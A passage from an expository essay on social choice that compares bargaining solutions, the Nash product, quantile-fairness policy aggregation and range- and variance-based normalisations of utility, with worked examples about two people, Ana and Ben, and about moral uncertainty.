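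### Equal shares of the greatest possible gain

Critics most often reject the last condition. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, also derived a unique solution for two people, from a different set of four axioms. Their rule picks the efficient agreement that gives both people the same share of the most each could gain without pushing the other below the baseline. Each share is a person's gain divided by that same person's maximum gain, so the unit cancels here too.

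Ana could gain at most 10, from A, and Ben at most 10, from B. Their shares are equal when

(1 + 9p) / 10 = 1 − p,

which gives p = 9/19, slightly more than Nash's 4/9. Each of them then gets 10/19 of their greatest possible gain. Because D happens to be the worst outcome for both, these shares are also their values under the range rule. That rule adds the values and picks B, while Kalai and Smorodinsky make them equal.

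Adding and then removing an outcome G, worth 0 to Ana and 100/9 (about 11.11) to Ben, shows how the two solutions differ. With G available, both rules give Ana 5 and Ben 5.56, half of the most each could get. When G is removed, Nash's solution stays the same because G was not the chosen outcome. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, Ben's gain falls to 5.26 because the most he could get is now lower.

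Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's last condition with monotonicity. If new agreements become available and, for every gain one person might have, the most the other could get is at least as large as before, the other person should not end up with less. Nash's rule can violate this. Take two people whose possible gains are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), together with lotteries over these. Nash's rule picks (0.75, 0.75). If (1, 0.7) becomes available too, the rule switches to it because the product of the gains is higher (0.7 rather than 0.5625), and the second person loses 0.05. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would instead give each person about 0.77.

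Both conditions seem reasonable, and neither refers to units. So someone who avoids a common unit must still choose between rules, as with the safe scale factors for sums.

### From bargains to a ranking for society

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, extended the product to a whole society. They assumed that there is an outcome, which they called the origin, that is one of the worst for everybody. Society then ranks outcomes by

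W(o) = Σ log[uᵢ(o) − uᵢ(origin)].

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding the logarithms of the gains gives the same ranking as multiplying the gains. Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number a adds log a to the score of every outcome, which cancels when we compare two outcomes.

Multiplying also favours equality, because a gain of 5 for each of two people gives 25, while gains of 9 and 1 give only 9. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes a family of rules that differ in how heavily they penalise inequality. The sum is at one end, priority for the worst-off is at the other, and the product is in between. Apart from special cases, these rules add up a power of each person's gains, so rescaling someone's gains changes that person's weight. The change cancels only in the product. The other rules in the family need the assumption,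 which Moulin makes in *Cardinal Welfarism*, that comparisons between two people's utilities are meaningful.

Ng (1981) objected in *Bentham or Nash?* that, under the product rule, a barely perceptible improvement for somebody very badly off can outweigh enormous changes for others. If one person's gain goes from 0.001 to 0.003 and another's falls from 1,000 to 400, the product rises from 1 to 1.2. The objection still holds if we state each gain as a share of the most that person could have, so a defender of the product can't answer it by saying that 0.001 and 1,000 are in different units and can't be compared. The product also rises when one person goes from 0.1% to 0.3% of their maximum and another falls from 100% to 40% of theirs.

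The product also conflicts with Harsanyi's theorem. With D as the baseline, A gives a product of 0 and B gives 10, but an even chance of the two gives 5.5 × 5 = 27.5. The group therefore strictly prefers a coin toss to either outcome for certain, which the axioms of expected utility forbid. This preference may be attractive, since the coin gives both people a chance. However, it is unclear whether the group should multiply people's expected gains, as here, or average the products of the two outcomes, which would give 5.

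Browning and Veit (2021) raise the same difficulty in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*, their review of *The Pursuit of Happiness*, in which Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms propose maximising the product of people's pleasures. They add that products can't compare groups with different members. If a newcomer with a gain of 0.5 joins Ana and Ben, the product halves, but if we write the same gain as 50, the original product is multiplied by fifty.

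### Losses and zeros

All the examples above count gains from D, the worst outcome for both people. Now suppose that, if they don't agree, Ana and Ben toss a coin between A and B. This baseline is worth 5.5 to Ana and 5 to Ben. If we multiply their changes from it without restricting the options, the four outcomes score as follows:

| Outcome | Ana's change | Ben's change | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
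| A | 4.5 | −5 | −22.5 |
| B | −4.5 | 5 | −22.5 |
| C | −5.5 | 5 | −27.5 |
| D | −5.5 | −5 | 27.5 |

D has the highest product, although both people would rather toss the coin. Their two losses multiply to a positive number, so the rule can favour an outcome that makes both of them worse off. When only one person loses, larger gains for the others lower the product. If Ana's gain from A doubled, its product would fall from −22.5 to −45. Both problems are forms of the sign flip, and they depend on how many people lose. Logarithms don't help, because negative numbers have no real logarithm.

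Even when nobody loses, one person's zero gain makes the whole product zero. With the baseline back at D and lotteries left out, A scores 10 × 0 = 0, the same as D, although Ana much prefers A and Ben is indifferent. A would still score 0 if it were worth a million to Ana, because Ben gains nothing from it. Ranking A and D equally violates the strong Pareto condition, which requires the group to prefer A.

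If a companion is indifferent to every option, their gain is always 0. This doesn't affect a sum, but it makes every product 0, so the group can't use the product to rank anything until it removes that companion from the list.

Nash restricted the choice to outcomes that are no worse than the baseline for anyone, which excludes all losses. This suits bargaining, where people can walk away from a bad deal. In a society that has to adopt some policy, it gives everyone a veto and most benefits whoever is happiest with the baseline. If C is the baseline, Ben already has the best he can get, so only B, C and lotteries between them remain. All of these score 0, so the rule doesn't favour B over C, even though moving to B would help Ana without hurting Ben.

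Putting the baseline at the worst outcome, as Nakamura and Kaneko did, rules out losses without giving anyone a veto. Anyone who gets their worst outcome still has a gain of zero, and Arrow's worry about outcomes that nobody would choose still applies. For example, E is worth 0 to Ana and −90 to Ben. No outcome is worse than E for either of them, so E replaces D as the baseline, and Ben's gains become 100 − 10p. The product (1 + 9p)(100 − 10p) rises until p = 1, so the rule picks A for certain. If D had remained the baseline, E would have made no difference.

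### What justifies a baseline

The answers vary a great deal with the baseline:

| Baseline | Probability of A under the product rule | Probability of A under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule |
|---|---|---|
| D | 4/9 | 9/19 |
| An even chance of A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| E | 1 | 9/10 |

With the coin toss as the baseline, no agreement is better for both, so they simply toss the coin.

In a real negotiation, the baseline is whatever happens if the talks fail, but using it doesn't necessarily make the result fair. Suppose Ben arranges a private fallback worth 5 to himself and nothing to Ana. The product rule then gives A a probability of 7/36, or about 0.19, down from 0.44. This is a plausible prediction of how bargaining ends, but as a principle of justice it rewards Ben for having a fallback.

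Anyone who wants a fair baseline has to argue for it, and the candidates differ. One could use the payoff each person can guarantee alone, or the result of letting a randomly chosen member decide. For dividing goods, receiving nothing or an equal split looks natural, although receiving nothing works badly when there are burdens to divide. Narens and Skyrms, as Browning and Veit describe them, base the zero on experience. They propose that an experience has zero intensity if having it for a while is exactly as good as not having it at all. This gives a meaningful boundary between pleasure and pain, but an outcome can still please some people and hurt others, and Narens and Skyrms see no obvious way to combine the two in that case.

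Multiplying utilities therefore removes the need for a common unit but requires a choice of zero point. This works well where there is an obvious baseline, but poorly for a society ranking policies that will help some people and harm others.

### Do people multiply?

Moore and colleagues tested which rule matches ordinary judgements of compromise. They asked participants to imagine advising a local health department on three proposals that would affect three groups of 33 people. The proposals would cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or would lengthen lives. In one scenario the savings per visit, in dollars, were:

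| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Adding favours proposal two and multiplying favours proposal three. The two methods disagreed in 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios (about 0.8%) when every outcome was 1, 51 or 101, and in about 17% of scenarios when outcomes were random numbers from 1 to 101.

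The participants were US adults on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online tasks. Of 3,239 people who took a qualifying test on reading charts, 646 passed. Each condition of the main experiment had 102 participants. They saw a bar chart whose area corresponds to the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume corresponds to the product, both charts, or none. For the scenarios built from 1, 51 and 101, the researchers collected 216 responses per condition to cases in which the methods disagree:

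| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

Guessing would give 33% for each. The product did best with the chart designed to favour the sum, so the charts did not simply push people towards the calculation they showed. But many participants seem to have been confused without charts. When adding and multiplying favoured the same proposal, it got only 56 of 132 responses (42%) without charts, compared with 64% to 76% with them.

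Moore and colleagues asked language models the same questions. GPT-4 never chose the proposal with the highest sum in the 288 cases where the two methods disagreed, but when they agreed, it beat chance only if the prompt described the volume calculation.

These results count against adding up dollars or days, but not necessarily against adding up utilities. If each extra dollar matters less to people who have already saved a lot, a sum of utilities can also favour proposal three. The researchers point out that with logarithmic utility, the sum and the product always give the same ranking. They also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality. At two mild settings of the penalty, its rankings never conflicted with the product's in these scenarios, so the data cannot distinguish between the two rules. Asking for the "best compromise" may also have steered people towards proposals that every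 group could accept.

The experiment also did not test the two features that distinguish products from sums. All groups' outcomes were in the same unit, and all were positive when counted from zero. The product depends heavily on where zero is set. If each group had already saved $100 and the participants counted total savings, the product would be 101 × 201 × 201 = 4,080,501 for proposal two and 151³ = 3,442,951 for proposal three. Multiplying would then favour proposal two, as adding does.

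### Counting the policies that a person likes less

Some rules need neither a common unit nor a baseline. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) consider people who want a machine to act in different ways. Each person has a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every state of the environment, and ranks the machine's possible policies by the average reward they bring. Like a utility function, a reward function inferred from behaviour has an arbitrary unit and zero, so the researchers avoid adding different people's rewards.

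They score a policy by the share of all possible policies that the person likes no better. They describe each policy by how often it leads the machine to take each action in each state. The possible lists of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. A person's average reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the policies worth no more than a given one lie on one side of a flat cut through the solid. The score is the fraction of the volume on that side. Rescaling or shifting the rewards does not move the cut, and negative rewards cause no difficulty. The method leaves out anyone who is indifferent between all policies.

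Ana and Ben give the simplest case, with one state and four actions, A to D. A policy is then any lottery over the four outcomes, and the lotteries form a tetrahedron. Working out the volumes for a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise B gives

Ana's score = 1 − 0.81(1 − p)³,
Ben's score = 3(1 − p)² − 2(1 − p)³.

Alamdari and colleagues propose maximising the lowest score, which they call quantile fairness. The two scores are equal at p ≈ 0.33, where Ana and Ben each like the result at least as much as about 75% of all lotteries. Other voting methods can be adapted in the same way. Adding the scores, a continuous version of the points method that Arrow criticised, gives A a probability of about 0.29. Another method counts how many people score a policy above some threshold, and another lets each group of people veto a share of the policies equal to its share of the population.

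Under quantile fairness, some policy always gives everyone a score of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many people there are and however much they disagree. The proof uses a theorem from 1960, by which any flat cut through the solid's centre of gravity leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Everyone therefore likes the policy at the centre at least as much as 1/e of the alternatives. The centre doesn't depend on what people want, so its score serves only as a minimum, and the rule is to look for a better policy.

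In the researchers' simulations, a machine guarded five warehouses but could check only one at a time. People cared about different warehouses, and their rewards had randomly chosen scales. With five people who each cared about one warehouse, maximising the sum of rewards produced a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means perfect equality, while quantile fairness produced 0.02. With ten people who cared about random sets of warehouses, the figures were 0.20 and 0.06. These results confirm that adding rewards in arbitrary units can treat people very unequally. The simulations didn't include a normalised sum, so they don't show whether quantile fairness beats one. The researchers also measured equality on the zero-to-one scale, so they needed a normalisation to judge the results.

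The method replaces the common unit with a measure over outcomes, because it treats equal volumes of policies as equally important. Ana gets almost nothing from three of the four outcomes, so most lotteries are poor for her. One that gives her 3.9 out of 10 ranks above three quarters of them, while Ben needs 6.7 to reach the same score. Her many bad outcomes increased her influence under Sen's sum rule by making her scale factor small, but here they make her seem easy to satisfy, and she gets a lower chance of A than under either bargaining solution with D as the baseline.

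## Axioms for the zero-to-one scale, from 1995

Some writers returned to summing utilities and looked for a reason to accept the range rule's unit. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that this rule follows from the idea of preference satisfaction itself. Several economists have since derived it from axioms about how a group should rank gambles.

### Hausman's argument

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, examined the theory that people's welfare is the satisfaction of their preferences. A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers, whether or not the person feels satisfied. On this theory, a utility only indicates where an outcome stands in someone's ranking, so comparing Ana's welfare with Ben's means comparing how high each stands in their own ranking.

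If the rankings contain only an order, we can match only their tops and bottoms. We can't locate a middling outcome by counting the alternatives above and below it, because there is no natural way to count alternatives, and once gambles are included there are infinitely many on both sides. Hausman added that even a workable count would be morally irrelevant, because it would depend on what each person happens to be able to imagine.

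Utilities over gambles help us compare people only if they are bounded. If Ana's and Ben's scales have no top or bottom, the distance above and below every outcome is infinite for both of them, so these distances give no basis for comparison. Hausman argued that if both scales are bounded, the only correct comparison puts everyone's bottom at 0 and top at 1.

Hausman argued from the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction, not from fairness. When Ana and Ben are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfied, so on this theory neither can be worse off than the other. Anyone who insists that Ana's worst outcome is worse than Ben's must have another notion of welfare in mind. Hausman also imagined a case in which Ana's preferences change to match Ben's, while she stays at the bottom of her ranking and her welfare stays the same. She then has the same preferences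 and position as Ben, so they must be equally well off. If she had been worse off than Ben before, her welfare would have had to change, which contradicts the assumption that it stayed the same.

The scale has to cover everything a person has conceived of, not just the available options. People who are good at imagining bliss therefore count as worse off, and people who are good at imagining misery count as better off. Hausman accepted this consequence and concluded that welfare is not preference satisfaction. He argued that benevolence and justice require comparisons between people, that the preference theory permits only comparisons on this scale, and that these comparisons give implausible answers.

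In a later Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Hausman's paper, one participant objected that the rule makes taking a bacterium from its worst state to its best as good as doing the same for a human. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally, and that utilitarianism may be at fault rather than the rule.

### Is it the only possible comparison?

Weintraub argued in a 1996 critical note, also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, that Hausman had failed to show that the zero-to-one comparison is the only one. She also warned that if we reject every theory of welfare that doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons, we may have to reject other plausible theories too.

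Hausman's claim is strongest at the ends of the scale and weaker in the middle. If full satisfaction is the same for everyone, Sen's sum rule must be wrong, because it gives Ana 0.909 for her best outcome and Ben 0.5 for his. But the quantile scores of Alamdari and colleagues also run from 0 to 1 and use only people's preferences, and they can differ from the zero-to-one scale between those ends. A lottery with about a 33% chance of A and otherwise B gives Ana and Ben the same quantile score, but on the zero-to-one scale she gets 0.39 and he gets 0.67. The quantile score depends on which alternatives are on the list, but that is no reason to prefer the zero-to-one scale, which depends on them too, as Hausman admitted when he discussed people with vivid imaginations.

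Adding people's values also requires more than he argued for. Suppose that everyone's degree of satisfaction is the square of their value on the zero-to-one scale. Everyone's tops and bottoms still match, and every comparison of who is better off stays the same. Now suppose one person moves from 0 to 0.5 and another from 1 to 0.6. The sum of the original values rises by 0.1, but the sum of the squares falls by 0.39. We can't work out which sum to use just from knowing that two people are equally well off at the top and at the bottom.

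### Which outcomes are irrelevant?

Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens approached the range rule through Arrow's problem, looking for a method that turns any list of individual preferences over gambles into a group preference over gambles. Sen had shown that Arrow's impossibility result also holds in this setting, so they had to give up independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Under Arrow's condition, every other outcome is irrelevant to how the group ranks a pair. Dhillon and Mertens counted an outcome as irrelevant only if it is redundant, meaning that everyone is indifferent between it and the same gamble over the remaining outcomes. Adding a redundant outcome creates no new combination of expected utilities, so they required that it not change the group's ranking of the others.

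This weaker condition still excludes many rules. Suppose we add an outcome H that both Ana and Ben find exactly as good as a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B. H is worth 9.1 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Under Sen's sum rule, Ana's scale factor rises from 11 to 20.1 and Ben's from 20 to 21. Her gap between A and B is now 0.448 and his is 0.476, so the group switches from A to B. The group also switches under the variance rule if every outcome on the list has equal weight. Adding H doesn't affect the range rule, because a gamble can't be better than a person's best outcome or worse than their worst.

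Dhillon and Mertens also required equal treatment of people, a weak monotonicity condition and a form of continuity. Börgers and Choo point out that without continuity, someone's weight could depend on how many others share their preferences. But the usual kind of continuity would exclude the range rule itself. Take three outcomes and two people with the normalised functions

(1, 0.5 + ε, 0) and (0, 0.5 − 0.5ε, 1),

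where ε is a small positive number. The sums are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1, so the group strictly prefers the second outcome however small ε is. When ε reaches zero, the group becomes indifferent between all three. Dhillon and Mertens therefore had to define continuity in a more intricate way.

Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, tried to replace this condition because she thought it had no clear ethical meaning. Her alternative extends the Pareto condition from individuals to subgroups. If we split a society in two and each half collectively prefers one gamble to another, the whole society must prefer it too. This axiom, equal treatment and the condition on redundant outcomes were together supposed to yield the range rule. She remarked that if any one axiom makes people's utilities comparable, it must be equal treatment, which forbids using different scales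 for different people.

Dhillon published the work in 1998, and in 2017 Börgers and Choo published a counterexample to a result it relies on. They reported that the errors affect both the statement and the proof of the main theorem, and that they did not know whether these errors could be repaired. In 2024 Karni and Weymark still described the correctness of her axiomatisation as an open question.

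### Why only the ends of the scale count

Börgers and Choo gave a simpler derivation, based on the choices of a planner who knows everyone's preferences. They ask how much of one person's chance of their best outcome the planner would give up to increase another's. Moving from B to A raises Ana's value on the zero-to-one scale by 0.9 and lowers Ben's by 1, so a planner who is indifferent between A and B gives Ben 0.9 times Ana's weight.

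The Pareto condition and the axioms of expected utility already give everyone a positive weight, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Börgers and Choo add three axioms about these rates of exchange:

- Separability: the rate between two people depends only on their own preferences.
- Invariance: the rate stays the same when one person changes their mind about a redundant outcome and the outcome remains redundant.
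- Anonymity: the planner treats people symmetrically.

With at least three people, separability makes each person's weight depend only on that person's own preferences, so a planner cannot give extra weight to people because their tastes are unusual in the group. Invariance also prevents the planner from giving less weight to tastes the planner considers bad.

Invariance greatly restricts how a person's weight can depend on her preferences. Suppose everyone except Ana is indifferent between three outcomes, and she ranks the second between the first and the third. The second is redundant, because everyone, including Ana, is indifferent between it and some gamble on the other two. If she comes to like it more or less, but still ranks it between them, it stays redundant, so by invariance her weight can't change. By separability, her weight doesn't depend on the others' preferences, so the same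 holds when they aren't indifferent.

We can now alter Ana's preferences one outcome at a time. We start with the values (1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0), then raise the third to 1, lower the first to 0.1, lower the second to 0, raise the fifth to 0.2 and raise the fourth to 0.5. This gives (0.1, 0, 1, 0.5, 0.2), a different set of preferences. At every step, we left alone one outcome worth 1 and another worth 0, so Ana's weight never changed. The weight on her zero-to-one function therefore can't depend on her average, her variance or how many outcomes she likes. Anonymity then makes everyone's weight equal.

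The proof applies only to a restricted collection of preferences, in which no two people have the same preferences. To construct the collection, Börgers and Choo need more than six times as many outcomes as people. They consider this reasonable for some problems, since there are probably more possible income tax codes than US citizens. They leave open whether there is a natural version for all preferences over gambles. They offer the axioms as a description of a planner's choices and don't claim that a planner ought to follow them.

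### Equal ends by assumption

Other derivations compare people's best and worst outcomes more directly. Edi Karni's, published in 1998, covers allocations in which different people may face different gambles. As Karni and Weymark explain, its central assumption is that the same mixture of best and worst outcomes makes everyone equally well off. For example, Ana with a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst is as well off as Ben with the same chances of his. If Ana instead has a 70% chance of her best outcome and Ben a 40% chance of his, Karni's impartiality axiom requires society to be indifferent to swapping those chances. Ana would lose three tenths of her range from worst to best, and Ben would gain three tenths of his, so society must give the two ranges equal weight.

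Uzi Segal considered how to divide a bundle of resources, part or all of which may go unused. The assumption that does the work is in the title of his article of 2000, *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad*. If society is indifferent between giving everything to Ana and giving everything to Ben, and each gets nothing when the other gets everything, their weights must satisfy

w_Ana · [u_Ana(everything) − u_Ana(nothing)] = w_Ben · [u_Ben(everything) − u_Ben(nothing)].

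Each person's weight is therefore inversely proportional to their range. This is plausible for a shared inheritance, where everyone has a claim to the same bundle, but a dictatorship has no obvious equivalent when a group chooses between policies that affect everyone.

In 2021 Florian Brandl extended relative utilitarianism to the kind of uncertainty the statistician Leonard Savage studied, where people hold their own beliefs about how likely events are. Brandl's rule averages those beliefs.

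### Equal weights from two-person conflicts

Karni and Weymark add one axiom, impartiality, to Harsanyi's assumptions about a single set of preferences. It applies when one person prefers gamble p, another prefers gamble q and everyone else is indifferent. The strength of each preference is the difference between the gambles' values on the zero-to-one scale. If the two opposing preferences are equally strong, the group must be indifferent between p and q.

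Write Φ for a person's zero-to-one function. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group ranks gambles by a weighted sum of these functions with positive weights. If Ana and Ben have opposing preferences of equal strength, the group is indifferent, so

w_Ana · [Φ_Ana(p) − Φ_Ana(q)] = w_Ben · [Φ_Ben(q) − Φ_Ben(p)].

The two brackets are equal and positive, so the weights are equal. The same argument applies to every pair of people, provided each pair has at least one such conflict.

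Harsanyi's third assumption guarantees this, because it gives each person a pair of gambles that matters to nobody else. Only Ana cares whether the group gets B or C, with a strength of 0.1, and only Ben cares whether it gets C or D, with a strength of 1. We first weaken Ben's preference by replacing C in his pair with a 10% chance of C and otherwise D, which he prefers to D with a strength of 0.1. We then combine the two pairs so that Ana's and Ben's interests conflict:

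| Gamble | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| p: 50% B, 50% D | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| q: 55% C, 45% D | 0 | 0.55 |

Ana prefers p by 0.05 and Ben prefers q by 0.05. The axiom makes the group indifferent between p and q, so Ana's and Ben's weights are equal. This holds for any number of other people, because they would all be indifferent between the gambles in each original pair, and so between p and q.

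In 1998 Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont wrote that it seemed impossible to derive equal weights without a condition that links different sets of preferences, such as requiring the group's ranking to stay the same when people exchange preferences. Karni and Weymark avoid such a condition by using the strengths of preference as the extra information.

The proof would also work with other measures of strength. If we measured strength by differences under Sen's sum rule, impartiality would require equal weights on Sen's functions, and the group would choose A instead of B. We could also use the variance rule. Impartiality requires treating equally strong preferences equally, but which preferences are equally strong depends on the measure.

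Karni and Weymark make that choice as a normative judgement, and don't claim that theirs is the only way to measure strength of preference. Börgers and Choo reason in the opposite direction, inferring from the planner's indifference between two gambles that the planner considers the opposing preferences equally strong. Ana's and Ben's own choices don't establish the comparison in either case. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* makes the general point that choice behaviour alone doesn't determine how the strengths of different people's preferences compare.

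### Does this kind of utility measure welfare?

Sen and Weymark's critique of Harsanyi, that expected utility need not be the right measure of gains and losses, applies to these theorems too.

On the zero-to-one scale, two people who enjoy the same things equally can have different utilities because their attitudes to risk differ. Suppose that each of three prizes would give two people the same enjoyment, and that both would enjoy the middle prize half as much as the best. The more cautious person finds the middle prize as good as an 80% chance of the best prize and a 20% chance of the worst. The other finds it as good as a 50% chance of each. Moving from the best prize to the middle one therefore lowers the cautious person's utility by 0.2 and the other's by 0.5, although both lose the same enjoyment. A group that seeks the highest total will ask the cautious person to give up the best prize.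 Gonczarowski and Segev acknowledge that people have criticised sums of utilities for depending on attitudes to risk, but think the criticism has less force when the sums are used for measurement or policy discussion rather than voting.

Karni and Weymark give three reasons for using differences in probability anyway. These differences are a natural measure of intensity, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested. They are easy to calculate, because the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its outcomes. Finally, if two people have equal and opposite claims over a change, they also have equal and opposite claims over any part of it.

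The sum of squared utilities lacks this last property. If Ana's utility rises from 0 to 0.6 and Ben's falls from 1 to 0.8, her square rises by 0.36 and his falls by the same amount. If both go halfway, to 0.3 and 0.9, her square rises by 0.09 and his falls by 0.19. A group that ranked outcomes by this sum would therefore be indifferent to the full change but would oppose making half of it.

Karni and Weymark call all three arguments contentious. Their main reply is that the observer who ranks outcomes for the group has to decide how to measure gains, and may choose the zero-to-one scale on ethical grounds. They accept that there may be an objective measure of each person's welfare, but consider it implausible that the zero-to-one functions would match it. If the functions don't match it, relative utilitarianism would not maximise total welfare. They question whether maximising that total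 would be attractive anyway, since it would favour people with a greater capacity for welfare. This reply answers Sen and Weymark's critique by giving up the claim that the rule adds up people's actual welfare. It persuades only those who share the ethical judgement, and the cautious person in the example has some reason not to share it.

In 2013 Yves Sprumont published axioms for a rule that uses the same zero-to-one scale but, instead of adding people's values, gives priority to whoever has the lowest.

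### Ranges over the efficient outcomes

The range rule remains sensitive to added outcomes, as Karni and Weymark concede. Dhillon and Mertens had limited this problem by assuming a fixed list of alternatives broad enough to contain each person's best and worst. But someone still has to draw up that list, and its worst entries affect everybody's weight.

Gonczarowski and Segev avoid the need for it by computing ranges only over the efficient outcomes and gambles. They also want a number that says how far an outcome falls short, and not just a ranking. For n people, let

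V(o) = (1/n) · Σ (uᵢ(o) − lowᵢ) / (highᵢ − lowᵢ),

where lowᵢ and highᵢ are a person's lowest and highest utility over the efficient possibilities. The inefficiency of an outcome is the highest available V minus its own.

A and B both have V = 0.5 and an inefficiency of zero. C is worth −1/9 to Ana on this scale and 1 to Ben, so its inefficiency is 1/18. D's inefficiency is 10/18, ten times as much. This ratio means that the group is indifferent between C for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of D and a 90% chance of A.

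Gonczarowski and Segev prove that only this measure satisfies six axioms, apart from the choice of one overall unit. Several of the axioms are familiar, such as the Pareto condition and equal treatment. Others require that the inefficiency of a gamble be the average over its outcomes, that some possibility have an inefficiency of zero, and that copying a whole situation with new people not change the differences between outcomes.

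The remaining axiom is a limited form of independence. Removing outcomes must not change how much more inefficient one remaining outcome is than another, as long as each person's best outcome and worst efficient outcome stay as good as they were before. If we replace "worst efficient outcome" with "worst outcome" in this axiom, the new version and the other five axioms lead to the range rule instead. So the formal case for one rule over the other depends on whether the worst efficient outcome or the worst outcome should stay fixed.

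The researchers apply their measure to random serial dictatorship, in which people choose objects one at a time in a random order. Its expected inefficiency is never more than about 0.693. No method that uses only people's rankings of the objects can guarantee less than 1/2 − 1/n for n people, so none can reduce the worst case by more than about 28%. Comparing worst cases this way requires numbers that mean the same thing in different situations, which a ranking of outcomes can't provide.

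Even when dominated outcomes have no influence, an efficient outcome can distort the scale as badly as E did under the range rule. Suppose we add an outcome J that, like E, is worth −90 to Ben, but is worth 11 to Ana, slightly more than A. J is efficient because no other outcome is as good for Ana. Ben's range grows from 10 to 100 and Ana's from 9 to 10, so the gap between A and B becomes 0.1 for Ben and 0.9 for Ana. Hardly anyone would consider choosing J, but adding it turns the tie between A and B into a clear win for A.

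The scale factor can also be zero for someone who does have preferences. Suppose Cara has utilities of (1, 1, 0, 0) over (A, B, C, D). The efficient possibilities are still A, B and the gambles between them. She is indifferent between all of these, so her range is zero, which violates the positivity condition for a safe divisor. Gonczarowski and Segev exclude such cases, arguing that she has no real part in the conflict over how to distribute gains. Leaving her out doesn't affect the choice between A and B, but C and D are then judged inefficient without counting what she would lose under them.

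If Cara likes B slightly more than A, with utilities of (1, 1.001, 0, 0), she is no longer excluded. Her gap between A and B now counts as 1, the same as Ana's and Ben's, so B wins by two to one. Moving from B to D lowers her utility by about a thousand times as much as that gap on this scale.

Pearce's example of five children shows what the rule loses by ignoring dominated outcomes. The choice is between extra toys for four of the children and the life of the fifth. Both options are efficient, so each child's range is the gap between their utilities from the two options, and the toys win by four to one. Under the range rule, adding the outcome in which all five die reversed that result. Here it has no effect, because both original options are at least as good as that outcome for every child and better for at least four.

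## Equal variance as equal influence, from 2000

Under the axioms behind the range rule, a person's influence depends only on their best and worst outcomes. A rival approach takes all the outcomes into account. It grew out of a debate about how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is true.

### One person with several moral theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe Alice, who has £20 and could eat out or pay for bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do, but not how much she owes to distant strangers. By default, they advise maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness under a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, Alice multiplies its choiceworthiness under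 each theory by her credence (degree of belief) in that theory and adds the results.

This is Harsanyi's weighted sum with theories in place of people, and a theory's unit is as arbitrary as a person's. Suppose Alice has equal credence in two theories. The first assigns 10, 9 and 0 to three options, and the second assigns them 0, 90 and 100. The third option has the highest weighted sum, 50, against 49.5 for the second. But we could equally well write the second theory's numbers as 0, 9 and 10, and then the second option has the highest sum, 9, against 5 for the third.

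MacAskill and colleagues show that two theories can agree about some comparisons and still lack a common unit. Utilitarians count an extra year of good life equally for everyone, while prioritarians count it for less if the person has already had a good life. Both hold that saving two people in identical situations is twice as good as saving one. But suppose a prioritarian measures a life by the square root of its length, and a drug gives nine more years. For someone aged 16, the gain is 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, an exchange rate of 9 to 1. For someone aged 64, the gains are 9 and about 0.54, a rate of about 17 to 1. Because the rates differ, no single unit works for both cases.

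In his 2000 book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the range rule for this purpose. In each decision, Alice should assign the same degree of rightness to every theory's best available option, and do the same for every theory's worst. Lockhart defended this as fair competition between theories, comparing it to counting all qualified voters' votes equally, however strongly the voters feel.

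Andrew Sepielli objected in his *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006) that the rule treats theories equally even when much more is at stake under one than under another. In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013) he argued that it makes the ranking of two actions depend on which others are available, can assign inconsistent moral values, and can lead to courses of action dominated by others. He also found it arbitrary because, as Sen had argued in 1970, other formulas treat everyone just as symmetrically.

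Sepielli also denied that fairness has anything to do with how theories really compare, because a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, and appeal to equal treatment only where there is no fact about how two theories compare. Ana and Ben can complain of unfair treatment, so an argument from fairness is stronger when comparing people.

### Three measures of spread

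In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord replied to Sen and Sepielli that one formula does treat everyone more equally than the rest. They mostly discuss theories, but intend their arguments for people too. They propose three new divisors, each of which measures how widely a person's utilities are spread:

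- The standard deviation, √(average of [u(o) − mean u]²), which is the divisor in the variance rule.
- The mean absolute deviation from the median, which averages |u(o) − median u| over the outcomes.
- The mean absolute difference, which averages |u(o) − u(o′)| over all pairs of outcomes, including each outcome paired with itself.

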